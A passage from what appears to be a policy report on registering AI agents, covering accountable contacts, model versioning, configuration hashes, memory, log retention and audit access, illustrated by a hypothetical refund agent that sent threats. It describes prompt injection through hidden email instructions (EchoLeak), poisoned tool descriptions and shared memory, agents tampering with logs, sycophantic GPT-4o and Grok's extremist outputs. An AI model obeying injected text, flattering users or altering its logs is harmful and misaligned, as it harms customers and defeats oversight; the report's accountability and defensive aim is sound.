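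Deployers could abuse the entry for the accountable person in a different way. The travel company could name a junior employee who has never seen the system prompt, while the contractor's developers change it whenever they like. Even a senior person can't read every message. Kolt argues that relying heavily on human oversight is impractical when agents work faster than people, and that it defeats the purpose of using agents.

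The matplotlib operator, by contrast, had full control of the agent but little interest in exercising that control. Being named in a register wouldn't have made the operator more attentive, though the prospect of liability might have.

The register should therefore treat the named person as the one who must respond, and the company as the party that pays. Before the entry takes effect, that person should confirm that they accept the role, receive notice of every change to the agent, and can order it to stop. The halt contact should prove the last point by switching the agent off in a yearly test, and the entry should record the test date. If only the contractor had the password needed to stop the travel company's agent, the company would find this out during the test rather than while threats were going out.

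## Recording the model and configuration in use at the time

The register needs to record the exact model the refund agent used, the agent's exact configuration, and when each was in use. Without these, the authority can't tell from the register what was running at 02:10 on 14 March, even if the entry names the right people.

### Why "GPT-4o" is not enough

A model can change while its product name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within about a year of the model's launch. The April 2025 update made the model flatter users excessively, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

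Within six days, people who chose "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT could have been using any of these:

| Date in 2025 | What ran under the name GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | Either version, while OpenAI rolled out the new one |
| 25–27 April | The new version |
| Late on 27 April | The new version with a changed system prompt |
| 28–29 April | Either version, during a rollback of about 24 hours |
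| From about 29 April | The earlier version |

If somebody complained about advice ChatGPT gave on 24 April, the date would not be enough to identify which version gave it. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A company whose service used a model name that OpenAI could point to a new version would have had no reason to update its register entry that week.

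A dated model version, which the provider ties to one release and never reuses, solves much of this problem. The GOV.UK Chat entry gives one, the 14 May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4. Providers commonly offer businesses both dated names and names that move to newer releases, and a register should ask for the dated one. A deployer that prefers the moving name, perhaps to get improvements automatically, can log the exact version behind each answer where the provider supplies it.

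Deployers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as the travel company's past replies to customers. This produces a new model, so the entry should record both the fine-tuned version and the version it started from. A fault could come from the original model or from the fine-tuning, and only a fault in the original would affect the provider's other customers.

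Some agents use a router, a program that chooses a model for each request. The contractor might send simple refund questions to a cheaper model and disputes to a more capable one. The entry can list the models the router may choose and the version of its rules, but only the log can show which model wrote a particular email. The operator of the matplotlib agent switched between several providers' models, so a single "model" field would have been wrong for much of the short time it ran.

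### What a model's hash identifies

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a hash of 64 characters, whether the file holds one word or a whole model. The word "hello" gives a hash beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash.

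Registering a hash works well for models that anyone can download. In 2024 xAI released Grok-1 as a download of about 318 gigabytes, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. Anyone who has those files can hash them and compare the result with a registered value. A match shows that the files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the model behaves differently, since compressing a model to run on a smaller computer changes its hash even if it behaves almost the same.

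Only the provider has a rented model's files, so the travel company can't compute the hash and has to copy whatever the provider publishes. A registered hash also doesn't prove that the provider's computers were running that model when they produced an answer. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier identity scheme, by Huang and colleagues, for this reason. That scheme stores the model's hash as a fixed label that an outside issuer vouches for, so an attacker who takes over the issuer can vouch for a swapped model and no later check will detect the swap.

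The remedy proposed by Ramil and colleagues relies partly on behavioural checks, which can miss a changed model if the change lies outside what they measure. OpenAI's launch checks for the GPT-4o update, for example, included no test for flattery. The test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Specialised chips can attest to the software they have loaded, but Ramil and colleagues left these out of their design so that it would work on ordinary computers.

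The register has to identify the configuration as well as the model, because even a reliable model hash identifies only a release. All 2,000 companies that use the contractor's product could have the same hash in their entries, and the refund agent's hash would be the same before and after 18:00 on 13 March.

### Seven parts of a configuration

| Part | What to record | What could go wrong in the refund agent |
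|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The exact text or its hash | A new line tells it to be tough on repeat claims |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version and description | An update makes the email tool send drafts at once |
| Permissions | What each tool may do, and any limits | The agent can write to every customer |
| Memory | Where it is kept and who can change it | A false note about one customer affects the rest |
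| Surrounding code | The version of the scaffolding | A bug cuts off the end of long emails |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, reasoning mode and length limits | More randomness makes the wording erratic |
| Guardrails | The version and strictness of each filter | Someone switches off the filter for threats |

Some of these parts, such as a tool run by another company, can change without anyone at the travel company editing them. Ezell and colleagues point out that the description an agent reads to learn how to use a tool may contain hidden malicious instructions. The register should therefore include a hash of each tool's description, because a version number may stay the same when the text changes.

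Other failures happen without any change to the configuration. In one example, a customer support agent normally looks up a person's order history but sometimes gives generic advice because the order system has limited its requests. This would show up in a log that recorded the failed look-up, but not in any field of the register.

The register should record the sampling and reasoning settings actually in force, which are easy to overlook, including defaults that another company chose. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Other settings decide whether the model reasons at length before it answers. xAI's Grok 4 Fast, for example, uses the same model files with reasoning on or off. Willison tested it without setting the option, then discovered that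 OpenRouter, the service through which he reached the model, had turned reasoning on by default. The model's name and hash would not have shown this, because they would have been the same either way.

The software that starts the agent could hash each of the seven parts, list the hashes in a file, and then hash that file. The final hash identifies the configuration version and is short enough to copy into every log entry. The list is more useful for diagnosis because it shows which part changed. If the authority compared the refund agent's lists for 17:00 and 19:00 on 13 March, it would find that only the system prompt's hash had changed.

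### Two edits to Grok's system prompt

xAI's account of why Grok began discussing an alleged white genocide in South Africa is unusually precise about the prompt change. Neowin (2025) quotes the company's statement that somebody made an unauthorised modification on 14 May at about 3:15 in the morning. The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it. The company didn't name the person. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025).

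If xAI's explanation is right, this behaviour did not require a new model, so an entry that recorded only the model version would have looked the same on 13 May and 15 May.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, as IT-Online reports. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company planned stricter checks on employees and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The published prompts amounted to a small voluntary register, and they failed as one within two months.

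On 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison guessed from the published prompts that two lines were the cause, including one that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Two days later xAI blamed three different lines, which it had found through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions. Willison noticed that one of them, about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", had never appeared in the published prompt history.

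His guess was reasonable, but he examined the wrong text. Someone at xAI had to copy each new prompt to GitHub by hand. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison argued that this process was clearly inadequate and that the published prompts should update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new one.

The case also shows why a register needs the exact wording and not a summary. Another of the three lines began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". A deployer could honestly summarize that edit as "more conversational tone", and an investigator reading only that summary would probably overlook it.

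Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, doubted that the prompt could be the whole explanation, arguing that a small edit wouldn't push other companies' models into racism. His objection is fair. xAI's experiments are good evidence that the lines triggered the behaviour, but a better-trained model might have ignored them. An authority deciding whether to warn one deployer or all of the model's customers has to test the same prompt on other models, so it needs to know both the prompt and the model.

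Asking an agent for its prompt is a poor substitute for recording it. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its prompt, the system appeared to refuse, but it later emerged that the display might have failed to show the text. According to Willison, another attempt that seemed to succeed may have returned the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4, which the system could have found by searching the web.

### Registering a secret prompt

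Companies have reasons to keep prompts private. A prompt may contain business rules, and fraudsters could use the refund agent's to learn which stories earn a refund. A deployer can instead register a hash of the prompt and reveal the text only if an authority asks for it:

1. The deployer's software saves the exact prompt and adds a long random string to it.
2. The software computes the hash of the two together and sends it to the register.
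3. The register stores the hash with the time it arrived.
4. After an incident, the authority orders the deployer to hand over the prompt and the random string.
5. The authority computes the hash again. If it matches the stored one, this is the text the deployer registered.

Without the random string, a competitor who suspected that the travel company had copied a well-known prompt could hash that prompt and look for a match. But the string also makes it harder for an authority that has found a faulty prompt to search for other agents that use it. The restricted part of the register could hold a second hash, made without the random string, for such searches. They would find only exact copies, since even an extra comma changes the hash.

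A match proves that the text existed by the time the register received the hash and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent ever used it. The travel company could register a polite prompt and run a rude one. It could also claim to have lost the text, so a law would need to require deployers to keep it and penalise those who don't.

Two further steps make cheating harder. The software that sends the prompt to the model should compute the hash from the text it is about to send and write it into each session's log. The model provider also receives the full text, so it can check the deployer's hash against its own records if it has kept them.

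The system prompt may vary from one session to the next. A 2024 security analysis that Willison describes found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, account name and location. Hashing the completed prompt would give a different result for almost every user. The deployer should therefore register a hash of the template, which is the fixed text with gaps for such details, and log what the software put in the gaps. To check a prompt that the provider saw, the authority would fill in the template with the logged details and compare the result with that prompt.

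### What was true and what the register had been told

Every fact in an entry has a valid time, which is when the fact was true of the agent, and a record time, which is when the register received it. In the invented case, these are almost three days apart.

Suppose the travel company introduced prompt A on 1 February and registered it immediately. Someone replaced it with prompt B at 18:00 on 13 March, and someone reported the change to the register at 10:00 on 16 March.

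Anyone who looks at the entry on 15 March sees prompt A, which is wrong. No database can avoid this, because nobody has entered B yet. When B is entered on 16 March, a register that overwrites old values replaces A and may show the date of the edit. On 28 April the authority would see prompt B, "last changed 16 March", and could easily conclude that B came into use two days after the threats. It would then look for the earlier prompt, which the register has deleted and which wasn't in use that night.

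A register that keeps both times never deletes a line. It marks the old line as replaced and adds new ones, each with four timestamps:

| Prompt | True from | True until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 February, 09:00 | No end known | 1 February, 09:00 | 16 March, 10:00 |
| A | 1 February, 09:00 | 13 March, 18:00 | 16 March, 10:00 | – |
| B | 13 March, 18:00 | No end known | 16 March, 10:00 | – |

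On 28 April the authority asks which prompt was in use at 02:10 on 14 March. It looks through the lines that nobody has replaced and finds the one whose period includes that time, which lists prompt B. The authority can also check what a reader would have seen on 15 March. Only the top line was on record that day, so the reader would have seen prompt A. This could matter if a payment company had checked the entry that day before agreeing to work with the agent, because the company would have relied on an outdated entry through no fault of its own.

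The record time is also more trustworthy than the valid time, because the register's own clock sets it, while the deployer supplies the valid time. If the travel company falsely stated that B began at 09:00 on 14 March, after the messages were sent, the register would accept the claim. But the authority could see that the company made it only after the harm, and the hashes in the session logs would contradict it. If nobody reported a version, the register would hold neither time for it.

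A register should store every timestamp in Coordinated Universal Time, which does not shift for daylight saving. xAI gave the time of the May change in Pacific Standard Time, although California uses daylight time in May, so the recorded time could be off by an hour.

Databases that keep both times are an old idea. Alina Lorenz applied it to AI registers in a 2025 plan for a German national register, under the name *bitemporale Historisierung*. Peljto and colleagues describe the plan and explain the term as time-stamping and versioning all of the register's data. They audited two German platforms but couldn't tell from outside whether either does this.

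However, Lorenz's plan would mostly preserve the history of facts other than the model and configuration. *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland* (Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta, 2025) recommends fields for the dates when a public body switched a system on and off, but none for the model version or configuration. It deliberately leaves out detailed technical information about data, because this varies and changes so much that entering, updating and checking it would take too much effort for the little it would add to public transparency. That is probably right for a form that officials fill in by hand, but the argument is much weaker for a restricted technical part that software fills in.

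### Which changes should trigger an update

A register could require an update after every change, after material changes only, or at fixed intervals. The prompt change of 13 March would fare very differently under each rule:

| Rule | When the register learns of the change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Within seconds, if software reports it | Trivial edits bury important ones |
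| Material changes | Once somebody decides that it matters | People misjudge what matters |
| Every four months | Up to four months later | Brief changes leave no trace |

Updating a register at fixed intervals takes little effort and catches entries that people have forgotten. But OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within about five days, so a register that it updated every four months would probably not have recorded that version.

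Most existing registers use some version of a rule that deployers report only material changes. This keeps entries readable and spares deployers from reporting spelling corrections, but somebody has to predict a change's effects before seeing them. OpenAI thought its April update was subtle, and afterwards listed among its lessons that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

The length of an edit doesn't show how much it matters either. In July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI told it to avoid such searches, and later had to add three words, "even when asked", to the instruction.

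Lorenz's plan combines two of the rules. Peljto and colleagues list an automatic reminder every four months and a manual update after any substantial change. A public body would make its first entry within two weeks of starting to use a system and its final update within four weeks of stopping. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues would let the supervising authority impose sanctions, possibly fines, on bodies that fail to correct outdated information in time. Even under these rules, the refund agent's prompt could have changed every evening for a week without anyone missing a deadline.

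For tracing, software should report the hashes after every change, and people should write a short explanation only for changes they consider material. If they misjudge a change, the register will still have its hash, though not an explanation. A periodic reminder is still useful as a check on the software. Perhaps twice a year, it could prompt the deployer to confirm that the configuration in the register matches the one running.

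The program that loads the travel company's prompt when the agent starts should report whatever it loads to the register, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone approved it. If the company's approval process sent the report instead, the register would miss any change that skipped approval, as the May change to Grok did. The loading program is harder to skip. Emergency repairs should go through it too, because few people would remember to fill in a form while making one. OpenAI, for example, changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage.

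### Memory that changes by itself

All of these rules are designed for changes that people make, but an agent also changes its own memory, which is the notes it saves during one session and reads in later ones. If the refund agent handles hundreds of conversations a day and saves something from each, its configuration changes slightly every few minutes.

Memory can affect behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI found that users' saved memories sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, but had no evidence that they generally did. The agent in the matplotlib case could rewrite its own personality file.

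Whether a saved note belongs in the register depends largely on what it can affect. Reporting every note would flood the register and fill it with customers' personal details, but reporting none would leave out what may be the cause of an incident. A note that one customer prefers email to telephone matters only in that customer's sessions, so it belongs in the logs. A note that the agent reads in every session works much like a line in the system prompt. If one customer tricked the refund agent into saving "people who ask twice are fraudsters", the agent might treat the next 400 people who ask twice as fraudsters.

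Any text that applies to all sessions should count as part of the configuration, even if the agent wrote it, and the register should record a new hash when that text changes. For other memory, the register can record the rules: whether memory is on, who or what can write to it, how long notes last and where the deployer keeps them.

A hash of the memory doesn't help an investigator if the notes themselves are gone. The deployer therefore needs a running list of every note the agent adds, changes or deletes, with the time and session of each, so that an investigator can rebuild the memory as it stood at 02:10. This is technically simple but conflicts with privacy, because customers may ask the company to delete their data. One option is to delete the text of such a note but keep a record that it existed, so that the authority knows its reconstruction is incomplete. A deployer that can't accept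 these drawbacks could turn shared memory off, which may be the better design anyway for an agent that issues refunds.

### Model registers and links between records

The travel company can report its own changes but often can't know about the provider's. A separate register of models would make the provider responsible for reporting those. Each entry would list a model's dated versions, their hashes, and which version each moving name pointed to and when. Deployers would link to the entry instead of copying from it. When the provider pointed a name to a different version, it would update one entry, and thousands of deployers wouldn't have to update theirs.

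For a gradual rollout, the register would need to record overlapping periods of use for the old and new versions. On 24 April 2025, some users had the old version of GPT-4o and others had the new one, so an investigator would also need the session log to tell which version a session used. The provider should also keep old versions for a while after retiring them. OpenAI could return to the earlier GPT-4o only because it still had it, and an authority can't rerun the refund agent on a model that no longer exists.

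The model register only has to identify each release precisely enough for the authority to ask about the right one. Details of how the provider trained it belong in the provider's internal files. Those details would include OpenAI's explanation that the flattery came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check.

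In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a draft that proposes one way to link the records of a model, a framework, an agent and its logs. A framework is reusable software on which developers build agents, so it covers much of the surrounding code. Links of this kind would let the authority start from the log of the message sent at 02:10, follow the configuration hash to the travel company's entry, and then find the framework and the model version. If the fault was in the framework, the authority could look up every other agent whose configuration included the same release.

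## Activity logs and access to restricted records

The authority can see from the register that somebody changed the refund agent's system prompt at 18:00 on 13 March. The agent behaved normally all evening, and the threats began more than eight hours after the change. Perhaps the new prompt caused them but nobody made a repeat claim until 02:10, or perhaps an email that arrived at 02:09 contained a hidden instruction. The authority can't settle this from the register, but it probably could from the agent's logs.

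### System factors, context and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors are features of an agent that stay the same across situations, namely its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the situation and include vague requests, broken tools and misleading web pages. Cognitive errors are mistakes in what the agent does with its inputs. "Cognitive" refers only to flaws observable in an agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a human.

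Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four types of cognitive error with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. The assistant might overlook existing code (observation), miss that subscriptions need repeated billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

The error comes just before the harm, but system and contextual factors make it more likely. Each kind of cause needs different evidence:

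| Kind of cause | Possible example in the refund agent | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The new prompt makes the agent hostile | System prompt, change logs, logs of the scaffolding |
| Contextual factor | A customer's email contains a hidden instruction | Users' requests, text the agent retrieved, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive error | The agent mistakes a second request for fraud | Reasoning traces, answers and actions |

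A good register could supply the prompt's history and the tool versions, but nearly everything else in the last column comes from logs. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out what to do, are especially valuable because they can help identify all three kinds of cause. They can contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat. However, a trace doesn't always match the reasoning that produced the answer, so an investigator should treat it as a lead and check it against the agent's actions.

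Logs also record an agent's actions, while a register lists only its permissions. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this gap to the one in Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. For security incidents, they would also log everything the agent reads from or writes to memory, and whose identity it uses for each tool call.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 security researchers reported EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send someone an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot's language model reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the report.

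Ezell and colleagues could only partly diagnose EchoLeak from public information. Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter out the malicious email and to stop confidential data from leaving, but they couldn't tell why because its design isn't public. They knew the attack arrived by email, but not what wording would trigger it. They also couldn't determine whether the model had confused the hidden commands with the user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

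That last uncertainty affects the repair. Marking more clearly which text comes from the user might solve the problem if the model confused the two, but would probably achieve little if the model complied knowingly.

To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces, and a history of changes to Copilot's defences, including the repair. A register could at best have recorded the dates of some of those changes. It would also have named the model and Microsoft, though Microsoft's involvement was already known.

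### Fields that point to the logs

The logs are better kept outside the register, because few of them will ever matter to an investigation and they contain customers' names, bookings and complaints. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do many things for people, information about the agents may amount to information about the people. Agents may be easier to watch than humans, because their activity passes through a few companies. A government that held every agent's logs could misuse them, and a single break-in could expose them all.

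If logs stay where they are, the company under investigation often holds the evidence. Its staff could delete the most damaging logs, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may tamper with logs itself. To make tampering detectable, the deployer's software could send the register a hash of each hour's log, as it does for prompts. An altered log would no longer match its hash, and a missing log would leave a hash with no corresponding log.

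The register then needs five fields that lead to the logs:

| Field | The refund agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Who holds each log | Contractor (the agent's steps), model provider (prompts and answers), email provider (sent messages) |
| Contents and format | Inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool calls, in a format other software can read |
| Identifiers on each line | Deployment, configuration hash, session and any delegation record |
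| When each log is due for deletion | A period for each holder, such as 30 days |
| Preservation contact | Someone at each holder who can suspend deletion |

The first field lists several holders because each records different activity. The email provider's log can confirm that 400 messages went out even if the contractor's log is lost. The contents field should also list known gaps. For example, an agent that uses a web browser may log screenshots, which wouldn't show that the user had accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

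A preservation order should require a holder to keep certain logs, but not to hand them over. Since nobody reads the logs at this stage, an official could reasonably issue the order within hours and leave the decision about access to a court. The order should specify the deployment and the period, for instance from 17:00 on 13 March to 04:00 on 14 March, so that the holder doesn't have to preserve its other clients' data.

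The EU's AI Office can already order companies to keep data, and under the amended AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it can fine those that disobey. But the contractor's agent would normally be outside its authority because it runs on another company's model. If the travel company had used an agent made by the model provider, the AI Office could give orders to the provider but not to the travel company.

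### What remains after 45 days

A log is useful only if its holder keeps it until a complaint arrives and the authority issues a preservation order. The complaint about the refund agent took 45 days to arrive. If the order took another five, the holder would have needed to keep its logs for at least 50 days.

| Retention rule | Record of 14 March deleted on | Situation on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
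| Nothing kept | 14 March | No evidence |
| 30 days | 13 April | Evidence gone for 15 days |
| Six months | 14 September | Evidence safe for another 139 days |

Even six months can be too short, because the period starts when each log line is written, which may be long before any harm occurs. Suppose somebody had planted a false note in the agent's shared memory on 1 September, and the note led to the first threat on 14 March. A six-month rule would have deleted the record of the planting on 1 March, 13 days before the threat. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the same concern about attacks that build up gradually. A record of changes to shared memory takes up little space compared with full conversations, so a deployer could keep it for several years.

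Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the holder extends when an investigation needs it, and longer periods for agents that do riskier things, such as making purchases. This seems sensible, but the holder can only extend the period if somebody notices the harm in time. In the invented case, nobody who could have extended it knew about the threats before 28 April.

### The AI Act's logging rules

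In the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers must keep the logs they control under activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and deployers must do the same under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

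Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage. The list includes the time of each use and the people who verified the result. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that tool calls, memory writes and delegation have no prescribed field. A provider could therefore keep logs for six months without recording what an investigator needs.

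The phrase "under its control" is another limit. If the contractor runs an agent for the travel company, the travel company may control hardly any logs and so have few to keep.

The logging duties don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendment postponed them, along with the other high-risk requirements, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The main new duties since 2 August 2026 concern transparency, such as informing users and marking AI-generated content, according to the legal alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The refund agent isn't high-risk, so the logging duties won't cover it even once they apply.

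### What model providers keep

Without a legal duty, the authority depends on contracts. OpenAI's *Your data* describes the terms for businesses that build on its models, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* does the same for Claude. The period varies by service as well as by company:

| Service | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard access | Monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days |
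| OpenAI, agents service | Monitoring logs for 30 days, saved data until deletion |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and answers for 30 days |
| Anthropic, agents it hosts | Transcripts until the customer deletes them |
| Zero data retention with either company | No prompts or answers, with some exceptions |

Anthropic says in *How long do you store my organization's data?* that it deletes data from ordinary access to Claude models within 30 days, possibly sooner. OpenAI says its separate platform for compliance logs also holds 30 days of data, and a business that wants more has to download its logs continuously. Anthropic stores transcripts from some programs on employees' computers for six years by default. An investigator could not tell from a register entry that listed only "Anthropic" whether the logs last up to 30 days or six years.

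If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement. Four hundred threats in one night might well trigger a flag, so the authority should ask the model provider for records even after the normal retention period has passed.

European companies that want OpenAI to store their data in Europe must use one of four arrangements, all of which restrict either what OpenAI keeps or what its staff can read. A travel company that chose European storage to protect its customers could therefore reduce what an investigator can get from OpenAI.

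Zero retention conflicts with safety monitoring as well as with tracing. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this rule with a system OpenAI had announced, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI learns the type of problem but not the content, which customers can choose to share in an investigation. Anthropic soon announced a similar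 system. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storage in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, with alerts that go straight to the customer.

This is better for tracing than keeping no log, but it removes an independent copy. The model provider could no longer use its own records to check what a deployer says its prompt was, and whoever caused the harm might hold the only complete log. In the refund case, the customer is the contractor, because the model account is in its name, and the travel company might not have a copy either.

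Ezell and colleagues suggest strict conditions for zero-retention agreements. One useful condition would be that a deployer may ask its model provider to keep nothing only if the deployer or its contractor keeps complete logs for six months and lists them in the register.

### Traceability against privacy

Keeping more data for longer reduces privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed the risks of AI agents. The paper describes the conflict between traceability and privacy as a paradox. To hold anyone accountable for an agent, investigators need user identifiers, session data and some of the content, but collecting these can itself be a form of surveillance. The paper gives the example of a medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake. Somebody must be able to audit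 the agent, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients.

They propose several ways to reduce the conflict:

- audit trails in layers, so that a reader can see what happened without seeing everything
- access that depends on the reader's role
- disclosure of only the parts that answer a particular question
- cryptographic checks that nobody has altered a record
- separate retention periods for routine conversations and for evidence that regulators need

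The workshop didn't test any of these research directions. Jenkins and colleagues also say that technology alone can't resolve the conflict, because someone has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much accountability.

Suppose the contractor in the refund agent example set separate retention periods, deleting the text of all messages after 30 days but keeping each action's time, tool, configuration hash and message hash for two years. On 28 April the authority could still establish that the agent had sent 400 emails under the new configuration. It could also hash a threatening email from a customer's inbox and match the hash to a line in the log. But it couldn't read what the agent had read just before 02:10, so it couldn't tell whether that text contained a hidden instruction.

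The people who received an agent's messages often still have them, but its inputs and reasoning may exist only in the logs. The inputs are also often the most private part. For an agent that contacts customers and pays out money, a reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of the logs for six months under tight access rules, and the entries without that text for longer. Logs from an assistant that helps someone with health or family problems should be kept for a much shorter time, even though some of its mistakes will then be impossible to explain.

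### Three levels of access

A long retention period is less intrusive if few people can read the logs. Access to the register and the logs could have three levels:

| Level | Who can read it | Contents for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Everyone | Deployer, purpose, suppliers, form for urgent messages, retention periods |
| Restricted | Authorities | Model version, configuration hashes, permissions, account numbers, holders of the logs |
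| Released for one incident | Investigators of that incident | Relevant extracts from the logs, text of the system prompt |

Publishing the retention periods would tell customers how quickly they need to complain, though it might also help an attacker wait for the evidence to disappear. If the threatened customers had known that the logs lasted only 30 days, one of them might have contacted the authority in March.

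The restricted level resembles the non-public section of the EU database, though it would cover far more systems. Trade secrets are a good reason to restrict these records, since a competitor could learn a lot from a list of tools and model versions. But an investigator can be bound to secrecy, so trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse an investigator access.

For the third level, Chan and colleagues separate how detailed the information is from how many records someone can see. The information can be totals, individual records without names, or records with names. An investigator might see every record, only the results of an approved search, or only particular records they have justified requesting. Chan and colleagues recommend the minimum access that serves a legitimate purpose, and an independent third party could approve requests about identifiable users. The authority could begin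 with records of the 400 sessions without names and ask for names only where it needs to contact someone. Customers should be able to see the logs of their own sessions without this approval process.

The records investigators read should also be kept separate from the reports they publish. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident to force the victim to report it, hoping the report will contain confidential information. They recommend that reports use standard categories instead of free text, and that the categories be broad enough that nobody can identify a company from a rare combination of them.

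Each access to restricted records should also be logged. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, and the reviewer can't alter the log. The same rule for officials would make it easier to catch someone who looked up a neighbour's complaint.

### Who checks the entries

Fewer people can notice errors in an entry when more of it is hidden from the public. Peljto and colleagues, for instance, couldn't tell from outside whether anyone reviewed the entries on a German platform.

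The register's software can confirm without a human reader that a company number exists, that each configuration version has a matching log hash, and that the deployer's system has reported recently. It can't verify that the registered prompt is the one the agent uses, so an auditor has to pick a session at random, read the full prompt in the log, compute its hash and compare the result with the register. The auditor can also compare the tools the agent used with those it had permission to use.

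This could take place on the company's premises, so that secret prompts don't have to leave the site. Ezell and colleagues recommend similar on-site programmes for incident investigators who need access to a model. Deployers shouldn't choose their own auditors, because an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to overlook its mistakes. The AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. A register could do the same and pay them from a fee on every entry.

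Random audits are better for measuring the register's quality than for catching a particular dishonest deployer. Suppose auditors examined 60 of the contractor's 6,000 deployments each year and 5% of all entries were false. They would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), but a given dishonest deployer would have only a 1% chance of being audited. Auditors should therefore choose some entries at random and the rest by risk, starting with agents that can make large payments, have missing log hashes or have drawn complaints.

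Many false entries will probably be honest mistakes. Jenkins and colleagues cite studies of ordinary software in which the documentation had become outdated or no longer matched the code. If every error carries the same penalty, a deployer who discovers one has a reason not to report it. The EU's aviation rules are a better model. They require reports of certain safety events, but identifying details are removed and those who report are generally not punished. A travel company that found and corrected a wrong prompt hash before anyone complained should get the same treatment, but one that registered a polite prompt and knowingly ran a rude one should not.

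## Agents that no register lists

Auditors choose from the entries in a register, so they will never visit a company that didn't register its agent. If the travel company had left its refund agent out of the register, the authority could still have started by asking the company, because the emails carried its name. If the emails had also carried an invented name, the authority would have had no company to ask and no entry to look up.

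### Who stays out of a register

People leave agents out of a register for different reasons, and a legal duty would change the minds of only some of them.

Careless deployers are probably the largest group. Most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Employees can switch an agent on themselves, and suppliers can build one into other software. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes unapproved agents as common in most organisations and often unknown to directors. These are broad statements rather than measurements, but they fit the Scottish survey in which about a fifth of public sector staff used unapproved AI tools for work. Companies can't register agents they don't know about, though a legal duty to register would give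 them a reason to look for them.

Malicious operators have good reason to stay off the register or to register under somebody else's name. But many still depend on a model provider, because the most capable models run on providers' computers, so an operator who avoids the register can still leave records in an account with the provider. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets.

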